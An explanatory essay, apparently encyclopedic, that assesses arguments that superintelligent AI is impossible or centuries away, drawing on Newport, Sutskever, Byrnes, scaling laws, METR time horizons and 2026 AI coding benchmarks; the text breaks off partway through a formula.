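# Arguments that superintelligent AI is implausible or centuries away

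## What the claim says, and what would count as a theory of how to build it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on building one, noted that many leading AI companies say they aim to do so within the coming decade. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as the following year. By contrast, the forum LessWrong's entry on scepticism about advanced AI quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who once doubted that it would happen "in the next couple of centuries". Some critics hold that nobody can ever build it.

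Many doubters complain that nobody has a workable theory of how to build superintelligent AI. People often confuse whether this is true with what it implies about when such AI could be built.

### What superintelligence and AGI mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He meant an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He left open whether it would be conscious and how it would be built; it could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and cannot, for example, hold a real-time conversation.

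*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) has since set a much higher standard than Bostrom's. It requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that does the work perhaps ten times faster. Two forecasters could predict superintelligence decades apart just because one uses Bostrom's standard and the other uses DeepMind's. The sceptics' arguments should be judged by Bostrom's standard, because they mostly deny that anyone will meet even that one soon.

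Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is a system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work humans can do. Definitions differ on which humans are the standard. Genewein and colleagues use the median person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and scores AI systems with tests adapted from human psychological tests, covering ten areas worth ten points each. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a DeepMind scheme with several levels, including "expert AGI" at the 90th percentile of humans and superintelligence above all humans.

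Because AGI is measured in so many ways, people can say it has arrived without agreeing on what that means. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Four academics at the University of California San Diego had already argued in *Nature* that AGI was here, as Johnson reported for the university. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that such claims confuse benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

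This dispute has limited bearing on superintelligence. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* distinguishes how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (neural networks trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate. A superintelligence would have to be both general and highly intelligent, so a sceptic can grant that AGI is already here, in the sense of generality, and still hold that superintelligence is centuries off.

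### Impossible, improbable, or late

Let $T$ be the date on which somebody first builds superintelligence, with $T = \infty$ if nobody ever does. People who call superintelligence unrealistic may mean any of these:

- It is impossible: $P(T < \infty) = 0$.
- It is possible but improbable: $P(T < \infty)$ is above zero, but small.
- It is coming, but late: $P(T < \infty)$ may be close to 1, while the probability of seeing it before, say, 2100 is small.

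Each needs its own kind of evidence. To show impossibility, a critic has to find a limit of physics, logic or computation that stops machines short of superintelligence, and explain why the limit falls there. Genewein and colleagues list real limits on intelligence, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and problems that no program can solve. But they add that it is hard to tell from such limits whether any particular ability is out of reach, and a limit far above human level would not support the sceptic's case.

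To argue that superintelligence is achievable but unlikely ever to be built, a critic needs a reason to expect permanent failure, such as a prohibitive cost, a catastrophe that ends the research, or a ban that is never lifted. To argue that it is centuries away, a critic needs an estimate of how much work remains and how fast people are doing it. Evidence for one of these claims rarely supports another. Someone who predicts superintelligence in two hundred years has conceded that it is possible, and a proof that it is impossible would make every predicted date wrong.

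Writers often make these claims together. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote within three sentences that we "have no idea how to create such machines", that we don't know whether they are possible, and that they are many innovations away. Only the last claim bears directly on when they might arrive. In a comment on Newport's earlier essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a safety researcher who himself doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence asked him whether he meant "never", "more than 20 years" or "who knows".

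In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) lists these positions separately in a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, which he sorts into six categories. "Too Far" (superintelligence is hundreds if not thousands of years away) and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" are objections about priorities, while "Superintelligence is Impossible" is a technical objection. He observes that most people in the impossibility camp assign superintelligence a very small probability rather than zero, which puts them in the improbable camp by the definitions above. His replies are mainly about what to do, and they don't show that the sceptics have the date wrong. He answers "Too Far" by saying that making AI safe may take even longer than building it, and that superintelligence could arrive early. He answers the impossibility camp by saying that even a tiny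 probability, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs the doubt, but an argument of this form would justify worrying about almost anything. He allows that "No Obvious Path" may be true and calls it similar to "Too Far", but adds that the systems of 2021 showed no sign of hitting limits as long as computing power kept growing. *AI Risk Skepticism* was later enlarged by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) in a survey with the same main title, which also addresses sceptics who treat ignorance as a reason not to worry yet.

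### From "no theory" to "far off"

"No obvious path" and "too far" are similar only if something connects them. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Nobody has a viable theory of how to implement superintelligence.
2. Anything for which nobody has such a theory is far off.
3. So superintelligence is far off.

The logic is fine, provided "theory" means the same thing in both premises. The evidence is harder.

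The claim that nobody has a viable theory of how to build superintelligent AI covers everyone, including companies that keep their best work private. To support it, a critic would have to go through the routes developers are pursuing and give a reason why each one fails. The critic also needs a test of "viable" that an unbuilt technology could pass. If only a working example counts, then no technology has a viable theory until somebody builds it, and the premise is true of every future invention, whether it is close or centuries away.

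The claim that things without a theory are far off is a generalisation about the history of technology, so it needs historical evidence. To test it, one would pick technologies at moments when nobody knew how to build them and count the years until somebody did. The sample would have to include technologies that nobody has built yet, because the choice of cases affects the result. The waits would look short in a sample of famous successes and endless in a sample of perpetual-motion machines. One would also have to allow for effort, since the wait will differ between a field with a handful of enthusiasts and one with what Genewein and colleagues call historically unprecedented funding, researchers and computing power.

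A little algebra shows how much work this generalisation has to do. Suppose builders really do need the theory before they can start. Then

$$T = t_0 + A + B,$$

where $t_0$ is today, $A$ is the wait for the theory and $B$ is the time it takes to build the thing once the theory exists. The premise that nobody has a theory today establishes that $A > 0$. It does not say whether $A$ is three years or three hundred. A critic who wants "centuries" has to get the number from somewhere else, and a critic who wants "impossible" has to show that $A$ or $B$ is infinite, which present ignorance cannot do, because every invention in use today was once something nobody knew how to make.

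And the equation itself depends on the theory coming first. For some kinds of theory it doesn't have to.

### Three things "theory of implementation" can mean

A theory of implementation is an account of how to build something. It might be a design that specifies the parts and how they fit together, as a blueprint does for a bridge. It might also be a procedure that people have reason to expect will work, even if nobody can specify the result in detail, or an explanation of why the procedure works.

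Bread shows that people can have a good procedure for making something without an explanation of why it works or a detailed design. For thousands of years, bakers mixed flour and water, worked in some of yesterday's dough, left it somewhere warm, and baked it. They couldn't explain why this worked, because scientists didn't establish until the nineteenth century that yeast is a living organism and that its gas makes the dough rise. And nobody has ever had an engineer's design for a loaf that specifies the position of every bubble. A critic in ancient Egypt could have said correctly that nobody had a theory of bread, even though bakers were already making it.

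The opposite case exists too, and it comes from AI. Mathematicians have a precise account of the most intelligent agent possible. Genewein and colleagues describe a measure by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who score an agent by its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simple tasks. In symbols, the score of an agent $\pi$ is

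$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi},$$

where $\mu$ runs over all computable environments, $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It starts out treating every computable environment as a live hypothesis, updates the odds as observations come in, and picks the actions with the best expected long-run reward. This is a theory of superintelligence, and a rather beautiful one. Unfortunately no computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. Approximations exist, but the brute-force ones need computing power that grows very fast for small gains. Genewein and colleagues compare the situation to thermodynamics, which does not by itself hand anyone a recipe for a combustion engine.

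The claim that nobody has a theory of how to build superintelligence may be false if "theory" means a mathematical ideal, true if it means a full explanation, and hotly disputed if it means a procedure. The sceptic's argument fails if it switches between these meanings. It is easy to agree that nobody can *explain* how to get superintelligence, and plausible that things with no known *procedure* tend to be far off. But it doesn't follow that superintelligence is far off, because a procedure can exist without an explanation.

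### How developers make today's systems

Developers build current AI more by following a recipe than by designing each part. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, more than a trillion in some models. These numbers start out random. Given a passage of text, the network outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next.

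Training compares those probabilities with the actual text. The penalty for each word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct word. If the passage reads "the capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39; at 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. A method called backpropagation then calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number would reduce the penalty. The program adjusts all the numbers slightly in those directions and moves on to more text. Some collections of training text contain three trillion word-pieces.

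Reinforcement learning usually follows. The system attempts many problems, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* uses the board game Go as an example. Developers write a program that is good at learning and have it play itself an enormous number of times, and it becomes good at Go without anyone having typed in the strategy.

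The same is true of language models, for a wider range of abilities. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers predicting the next word a special task because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model picks up abilities for which nobody directly trained it. People write the training code, choose the data and set the scoring rules, but they do not write the abilities themselves. An older tradition tried to write them by hand. Bostrom described one such project, CYC, in which a team had spent over a decade entering facts and rules of thumb, and he thought it unlikely to convince any sceptic that superintelligence was near.

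In 1998, Bostrom was optimistic about building superintelligence and preferred networks that learn. But he wrote that backpropagation, the method used to train today's giant models, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and did not scale well. His example is a reason to be wary of anyone's confidence, then or now, that a given method is not viable.

The bread comparison does not show that the present method leads to superintelligence. It supports the sceptic here, since a baker expects the next loaf to rise because earlier loaves did, and nobody has yet produced a superintelligence. Anyone who expects the method to work has to extrapolate from scaling laws (measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, data and computing power) and from theory. Genewein and colleagues find some theoretical support for the idea that today's methods could reach superintelligence,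 but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and they list continual learning and robust planning among the weaknesses of current models. They also think that people may build superintelligence before anyone has a unified theory of it.

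## The objection that nobody has said how superintelligence would be built

In autumn 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the early 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Cal Newport listened and was astonished that Yudkowsky explained at length why such machines would be dangerous but hardly touched on how anybody would make one. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport compared Yudkowsky to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker was so sure that anyone could clone one, and they would not be satisfied to hear that genetics is moving fast.

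In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, a podcast episode from the same weeks, Newport blamed what he calls the philosopher's fallacy. People suppose, as a thought experiment, that a superintelligence has been built, then work out the consequences in such gripping detail, over so many years, that they forget the first step was made up. Newport thinks this happened to a whole community around 2023, when ChatGPT had made anything seem possible and people went from asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived to asking what would happen *when* it did.

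Newport may be right about some of them. But he is explaining how people became confident, and they can be confident for bad reasons and still be correct. If his explanation is right, their confidence is poor evidence that superintelligence will arrive early, but that is no reason to think it will arrive late.

Newport returned to the subject in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly backed some of what Coxon said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale* that nobody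 has a theory of how to build one either.

In both essays, Newport is hardest on recursive self-improvement, the idea that people need only build an AI slightly better than themselves at building AI, which then builds a better one, and so on. He calls it a crutch that lets people discuss science fiction solemnly while skipping the technical details. He has a point, since "the AI will work it out" doesn't explain how to build the first AI that could do so. But the idea does replace a very hard problem, designing something far smarter than any human, with an easier one, building a system about as good as a human AI researcher. The easier problem is also unsolved, and whether the later steps would follow is a separate dispute, but reducing a big unknown to a smaller one is a respectable approach that engineers often use.

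Newport also seems to want an explanation of how to build a superintelligent system. On the podcast he complained that a widely read story of AI disaster by 2027 never explains the architecture of its superintelligent systems, and that no engineer can say exactly how to build one. The only hint he found in the Klein interview was Yudkowsky's remark that people craft a technology which then grows the AI. Newport took this as another reference to self-improvement. *In Defense of Superintelligence*, Dotterrer's reply to the podcast, points out that Yudkowsky was describing ordinary training, which leaves developers with a system whose inner workings they can't understand.

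Dotterrer's reading is better, and it weakens the demand for an architecture. Developers built today's language models by following a procedure, without a blueprint, so we can't infer much about future systems from the lack of one. A good reason to expect the procedure to produce superintelligence would matter much more, but Dotterrer doesn't offer one.

### What Sutskever admitted, withheld and predicted

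The best support for Newport's objection comes from Ilya Sutskever, who disagrees with him about when superintelligence will arrive. Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. He now runs Safe Superintelligence. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that the company has raised $3 billion and that little else is known about it.

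In that interview Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nobody knows how to build the systems they were discussing. He said he had ideas but wouldn't describe them. He also forecast that a system able to learn as well as a human, and to become superhuman as a result, would take "5 to 20" years. A sceptic will ask how he can predict when such a system will be built if, as he says, nobody knows how to build it.

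The most valuable evidence is Sutskever's admission that "we" don't know how to build superintelligence. He expects current methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out" before they get there. He thinks they lack reliable generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone designing a scored curriculum, because the teenager can tell from the start how badly it's going. Models need far more examples and guidance. Sutskever has a commercial reason to call his rivals' approach a dead end, because his company is selling investors on a different one. But he gains nothing from the admission, so it is decent evidence that in late 2025 a leading researcher with plenty of inside knowledge didn't know how to build superintelligence. It can't establish that nobody knew, and it is a year old.

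His silence is evidence for almost nothing. When Patel asked how researchers would have to rethink training to get humanlike learning, Sutskever replied that he had a lot of opinions but that people in the field no longer discuss every idea freely. How far this should move a listener depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{he has an idea that works})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{he does not})}.$$

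A founder who has raised three billion dollars would be about equally likely to keep quiet whether his idea was brilliant or mediocre, so his silence should leave the listener believing roughly what they believed before. Later in the conversation, Sutskever was more forthcoming about his progress. He said he has some ideas that he thinks are promising and wants to investigate whether they really are, which describes a research programme rather than a theory he is keeping secret.

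Sutskever didn't explain how he reached his forecast of five to twenty years, although some of what he said bears on it. He thinks AI research is now short of ideas more than of computers. People train neural networks on chips called graphics processors (GPUs). AlexNet needed two, and no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used more than 64. If the missing piece is an idea that can be tested on so few chips, many laboratories could test it now, so the wait could be short. But that doesn't justify saying twenty years rather than fifty. The forecast looks sensible if the gap is one more idea on the scale of the transformer, and much too soon if it takes ten such ideas, or one of a kind that nobody has come close to having.

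The admission and the forecast are consistent, but neither supports the other. The previous section split the wait into $A$ for the theory and $B$ for the building. The admission establishes that $A$ was above zero, and the forecast is a guess at $A + B$. A sceptic who quotes the admission but rejects the forecast should explain why the same man is reliable about only one of them. A fair explanation is that experts can judge their own ignorance better than they can predict the future.

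### The brain as proof that it can be done

Sutskever did give a reason for thinking that humanlike learning is possible at all. People do it, and he called that a proof. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who had pressed Newport to say whether he meant "never" or merely "later", made the same thought the centre of his reply in the comments under Newport's essay. It has three steps:

1. Human brains exist and can do things far beyond what language models can do.
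2. They do these things by running algorithms, which nobody has yet worked out, and not by magic.
3. Somebody who put those algorithms on chips could speed them up and scale them up enormously, and the result would be a superintelligence even if it never improved its own design.

The argument answers Newport's remark that nobody knows whether such machines are possible. It also shows that he was wrong to say that nearly all believers fall back on self-improvement when pushed. Patel suggested another route that doesn't require self-improvement, in which copies of one humanlike learner could take every job in the economy and pool what they learn, which human workers can't do. The third step of the argument is the weakest, because it assumes that speed and numbers would produce something far more capable than the best humans, which some critics deny.

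Another reader accepted that the brain is purely physical but denied that this makes superintelligence feasible, because working out exactly what the brain does might be incredibly difficult. He wrote that mind reading and uploading a mind to a computer ought to be possible too if thoughts are physical, and he doubted that anyone was near either. He also brought up fusion reactors, which are always said to be fifteen years away. Fusion is a stronger example than he made it, because the sun runs on fusion and engineers have still not built a commercial fusion power station. A working example in nature shows that something is possible, but not how long it will take to build.

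How long this wait might be depends partly on how simple the brain's method is, and Sutskever argued that it may be fairly simple. Humans see and move so well that evolution probably built in much useful knowledge over hundreds of millions of years, and anyone copying those abilities might have to recover all of it. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them reliably from few examples. That suggests people rely more on a good general method of learning than on a huge stock of inherited tricks, and a researcher might find such a method. Sutskever admitted that human neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make the task harder. He also said that he knows of no good hypothesis for how genes could make people care about something as abstract as their standing in society. The counter-reply therefore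 stands, since even an optimist finds parts of the brain mysterious.

Developers don't have to copy the brain, just as they built chess computers without reverse-engineering a chess master's brain. But the further a method departs from the brain, the less the brain's existence guarantees that the method will work. That guarantee is strongest for a faithful copy, which is also the method most hindered by the difficulty of reverse engineering. The brain's existence shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that a large language model, which learns very differently from a child, can reach it.

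Byrnes also addressed timing in his reply to Newport, who had told his podcast listeners that nobody is trying to clone dinosaurs. Byrnes asked him to imagine that tens of thousands of experts were trying, with billions of dollars, that nearly all of them thought it possible, and that the enthusiasts expected it to take five years and the hard-headed ones fifteen. In that case, he said, talks about fences would be sensible. He also said that three prominent researchers, François Chollet, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence but still think it plausible or even likely within twenty years. He argued that twenty years is a long time in this field, citing the AI of 2005 as a comparison.

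The revised analogy is much fairer, but it still doesn't provide a date for superintelligence, since fusion has also had experts and billions of dollars. The reader who raised fusion thought the experts' guesses rested mainly on vibes, and recalled that people in the 2010s expected self-driving cars to take off by the 2020s. That may be too harsh on Chollet, LeCun and Sutton. Their agreement is most useful for answering people who make a narrower mistake, which these three plainly don't make, of reasoning that if language models can't reach superintelligence then nothing can.

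Yudkowsky had been making that point when he lost his temper with Klein. Klein asked about people who think progress is slowing, and Yudkowsky complained about "Johnny-come-lately kids." To Newport, he sounded as if he thought nobody else had a right to speak. Byrnes and Dotterrer both took the reply as an argument: Yudkowsky began worrying in 2003, when researchers couldn't train neural networks more than a few layers deep, so his belief never depended on language models and wouldn't be weakened if they stopped improving. They are probably right about what he meant. But their reading helps Newport more than either of them noticed, because a belief older than every method now in use can't have come from the progress of those methods. Yudkowsky's reasons may be good ones for thinking that superintelligence is possible, but they are of very little use in predicting when it would arrive.

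### What AI can do with code

Most of Newport's case is about what people haven't explained, which is hard to check, but his claims about coding models are easy to check. In the 2025 essay, he supported his scepticism about self-improvement by writing that the best coding models struggled to produce programs more advanced than basic demos of "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and the AI writes it. On the podcast, he added that the models were levelling out at a depressing level.

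Newport's evidence was weak. He showed a post by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who called vibe coding a joke, and a chart of falling traffic to vibe-coding tools. Dotterrer noticed that the chart left out Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding agents (programs that let a language model write, run and correct code by itself). But better evidence for Newport's view was available at the time. Dubach describes a randomised trial from 2025 in which sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but thought they had been 20% faster, which is a reason to be suspicious of programmers' enthusiasm.

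A year later, the claim about demos is false. By February 2026, engineers at major technology companies were saying they had stopped writing code, according to *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026). Newport himself surveyed more than 300 developers that winter, and most told him they had moved from writing code to instructing agents. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it said that in a trial at the payments company Stripe, the model had made a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

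The AI companies have also turned over much of their own programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from the same month, gives these figures:

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's new code that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% (six months before) | 76% (May) |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that a Claude model could complete | about 4 minutes (March 2024) | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
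| Speed-up Claude achieved on code that trains a small AI model | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April) |

On the podcast, Newport had dismissed an earlier claim of this kind, that AI produced 90% of Anthropic's code, by saying it really meant that 90% of the programmers had an AI helper switched on. The 2026 figure counts the code itself. Anthropic's engineers were also each merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

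Sceptics still have some grounds to question the quality of AI-written code. Most coding tests check automatically whether a program works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. They would have rejected many that had passed the automatic tests. They also approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact accepted, so METR used that figure as the baseline for the AI systems.

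The coding company Cognition then built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argued that testing whether models write correct code is no longer enough, and graded them on whether a maintainer would merge it. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether the code works, but 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The previous Claude model had scored 13.4% on FrontierCode. Because the tasks are demanding and marked by professional standards, the new score shows ability well beyond basic demos, though still far short of a programmer who can work unsupervised.

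People who use the agents describe much the same mixture. One user told Lee, a technology journalist, that Claude Code was like a reckless and nutty junior engineer but had dramatically increased his productivity. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* (August 2026), Newport describes a senior engineer whose AI-written features twice crashed his company's product. His boss threatened to fire him if it happened again, and he went back to writing most of his code by hand. He said that the bugs were hard to spot in code that looked reasonable, and that it's hard to understand code you didn't write.

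Newport also argued on the podcast that a language model learns to imitate its training text, so it could write the code for a smarter-than-human AI only if it had seen many examples of such code, and there are none. The speed-up test is a small counterexample. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the test code four times faster, and Claude made it 52 times faster. Claude didn't need to have read a superhuman answer, because it could time each attempt and keep what worked. Reinforcement learning trains models in a similar way, by scoring what they try. The argument from imitation therefore fails wherever a computer can score the result. It may hold where nobody knows how to write the scoring rule, which is probably true of deciding which research problem is worth a year's work.

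Anthropic finds that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them at choosing goals. It concedes that it is unclear whether today's methods can produce the judgment needed to choose goals, and that getting past this obstacle might take a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. The company thinks this is unlikely to stop progress. But if a developer that depends on today's methods can't rule out needing another invention, then Newport's claim that key innovations are missing still stands, even though his evidence about coding no longer does. Anthropic's concession doesn't support his further claim that "many, many" are missing.

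Newport's own position has shifted. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, from September 2026, he noted that millions of developers use coding agents every day, and said only that such agents can't become superintelligent "on their own". His best remaining evidence is his August point that almost every recent breakthrough has come in programming and mathematics, where the languages are highly structured and training data is plentiful. This is a serious reason to doubt that the same methods will work as well on everything else, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI can help build AI, since that work consists largely of programming and mathematics.

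### Who has to prove what

Newport thinks that people who predict superintelligence should have to make their case, and he is surely right against anyone who calls it inevitable. Byrnes thinks that Newport asks for too much. He wrote that nobody has proof that a space heater next to the curtains will start a fire, but sensible people still move the heater. He guessed that superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, and he thought that anything from 20% to 80% was reasonable. He considered it far too confident to be 95% sure that it would take longer than that.

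Both can be right, because they have different claims in mind. "It will be here by 2035" requires a reason to think that every missing piece will turn up by then. "It might come within twenty years" requires much less, and it's all that Byrnes needs for planning. "It is centuries away" sounds like the cautious option, but it requires a great deal. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that superintelligence has the same chance $h$ of arriving in every year that it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives within $n$ years is then $1 - (1-h)^n$, and each forecast implies a value of $h$:

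| Forecast | Chance of arrival in any one year |
|---|---|
| 50% within 20 years | about 3.4% |
| 95% sure that it takes more than 20 years | below about 0.26% |
| 95% sure that it takes more than 200 years | below about 0.026% |

The real chance would rise and fall with funding and ideas, but the last row shows roughly what a claim of "centuries" requires. Anyone who makes it has to know that the yearly chance will average less than about one in four thousand over two hundred years of unforeseeable research. They can't know this just because nobody knows how to build superintelligence. If anything, that ignorance is a reason for doubt, because people who don't know what the missing pieces are can't be sure that they are hard to find.

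One could try to arrive at an estimate of centuries by counting innovations. Anthropic says that ideas big enough to change the whole approach arrive years apart. If one came every three years and each had to wait for the one before, it would take about 67 of them to fill two centuries. On the podcast, Newport spoke of a thousand steps between now and superintelligence, which would take three thousand years at that pace, but he was speaking loosely and didn't list them. He didn't say "centuries" in either essay. His objection that the AI companies haven't shown how they will build superintelligence is still fair. A critic who also wants to give a date has to go through the routes the companies are trying and say what is missing from each.

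## The proposed routes to superintelligence and what they have delivered

The leading AI companies are following roughly the same route to superintelligence. They train a large language model on a great deal of text, train it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and then repeat the process at a larger scale. Some well-known researchers think this will fall short of superintelligence, and investors have given them billions of dollars to try other routes. Two older proposals are to copy a human brain in software and to approximate a mathematically perfect agent. The claim that no viable theory exists covers all of these routes. For each one, we can ask what a builder following it would know how to do and what they would still have to work out.

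### More text and more computing power

Confidence in scaling began with a measurement. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that their prediction error fell along a smooth curve as the models, the training text and the computing power grew. For computing power, the curve is

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

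where $L$ is the average penalty per word (the $-\ln p$ of the first section), $C$ is the computing power spent on training, and $C_0$ is a constant. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives this exponent, along with 0.076 for the size of the model and 0.095 for the amount of text.

Suppose a model has an average penalty of 2.00. Ten times the computing power multiplies the penalty by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, and so does every further factor of ten:

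| Computing power | Average penalty | Typical probability given to the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| starting level | 2.00 | 14% |
| 10 times | 1.78 | 17% |
| 1,000 times | 1.42 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.00 | 37% |

Halving the penalty takes about a million times the computing power, so a sceptic can fairly call the returns poor. An enthusiast can reply that the returns are dependable, so a company can estimate what it will get for its money before spending it.

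Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, $D$ is the number of word-pieces in its training text, and the other letters are constants they estimated from hundreds of training runs. $E$ is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictor, because nobody can always guess the next word. They found that with a fixed amount of computing power, developers should increase $N$ and $D$ roughly in proportion. The 2020 curves had favoured huge models trained on relatively little text, so developers who followed them had been making their models too big.

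None of these formulas predicts what a model will be able to do. $L$ is an average over all words, and most words have nothing to do with any given skill. Suppose one word in ten thousand depends on knowing a certain kind of algebra. If the probability a model gives to the right answer for those words rises from 1% to 99%, its average penalty falls by less than 0.0005. A developer can therefore know that the next model's penalty will fall from 1.78 to 1.42 without knowing whether it will be able to run a laboratory.

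The penalty is still falling. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for its models before any reinforcement learning, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one unreleased model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as confirmation that training on text still improves models, and remarks on how closely the penalty tracks people's impressions of real-world performance. But OpenAI plotted the penalty against the date, while Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against computing power. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from scale and how much from better data or methods.

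### What reinforcement learning adds

Much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding came from the second stage of training. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, developers now train models on tasks with clear correct answers, such as writing programs and proofs, though most of a model's knowledge still comes from text.

Nobody has a good scoring rule for work whose success is vague or slow to show, and the evidence so far is consistent with this limiting AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on a test of unusual machine-learning problems, in a setup that developers hadn't targeted with reinforcement learning, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that test and could easily have missed a change. Epoch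 AI warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers grow such systems rather than design them. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the numbers inside a system, and they can read every number afterwards, but they can't explain how the numbers produce a given ability. A biologist with a printout of somebody's genome is in a similar position. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a reason to be afraid, because people could make something very capable without knowing what it will try to do.

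Scaling plus reinforcement learning is a procedure, in the sense used in the first section, with no detailed design behind it and no explanation of why it works. That doesn't show that superintelligence is far away, since people baked bread long before they understood why it rises. But without such an explanation, optimists can't say how capable the resulting systems will become. The main reason to expect anything from the method is what it has done so far.

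### How METR measures progress

The best-known record of that progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In METR's original paper, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed rating an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. They found that this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

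$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

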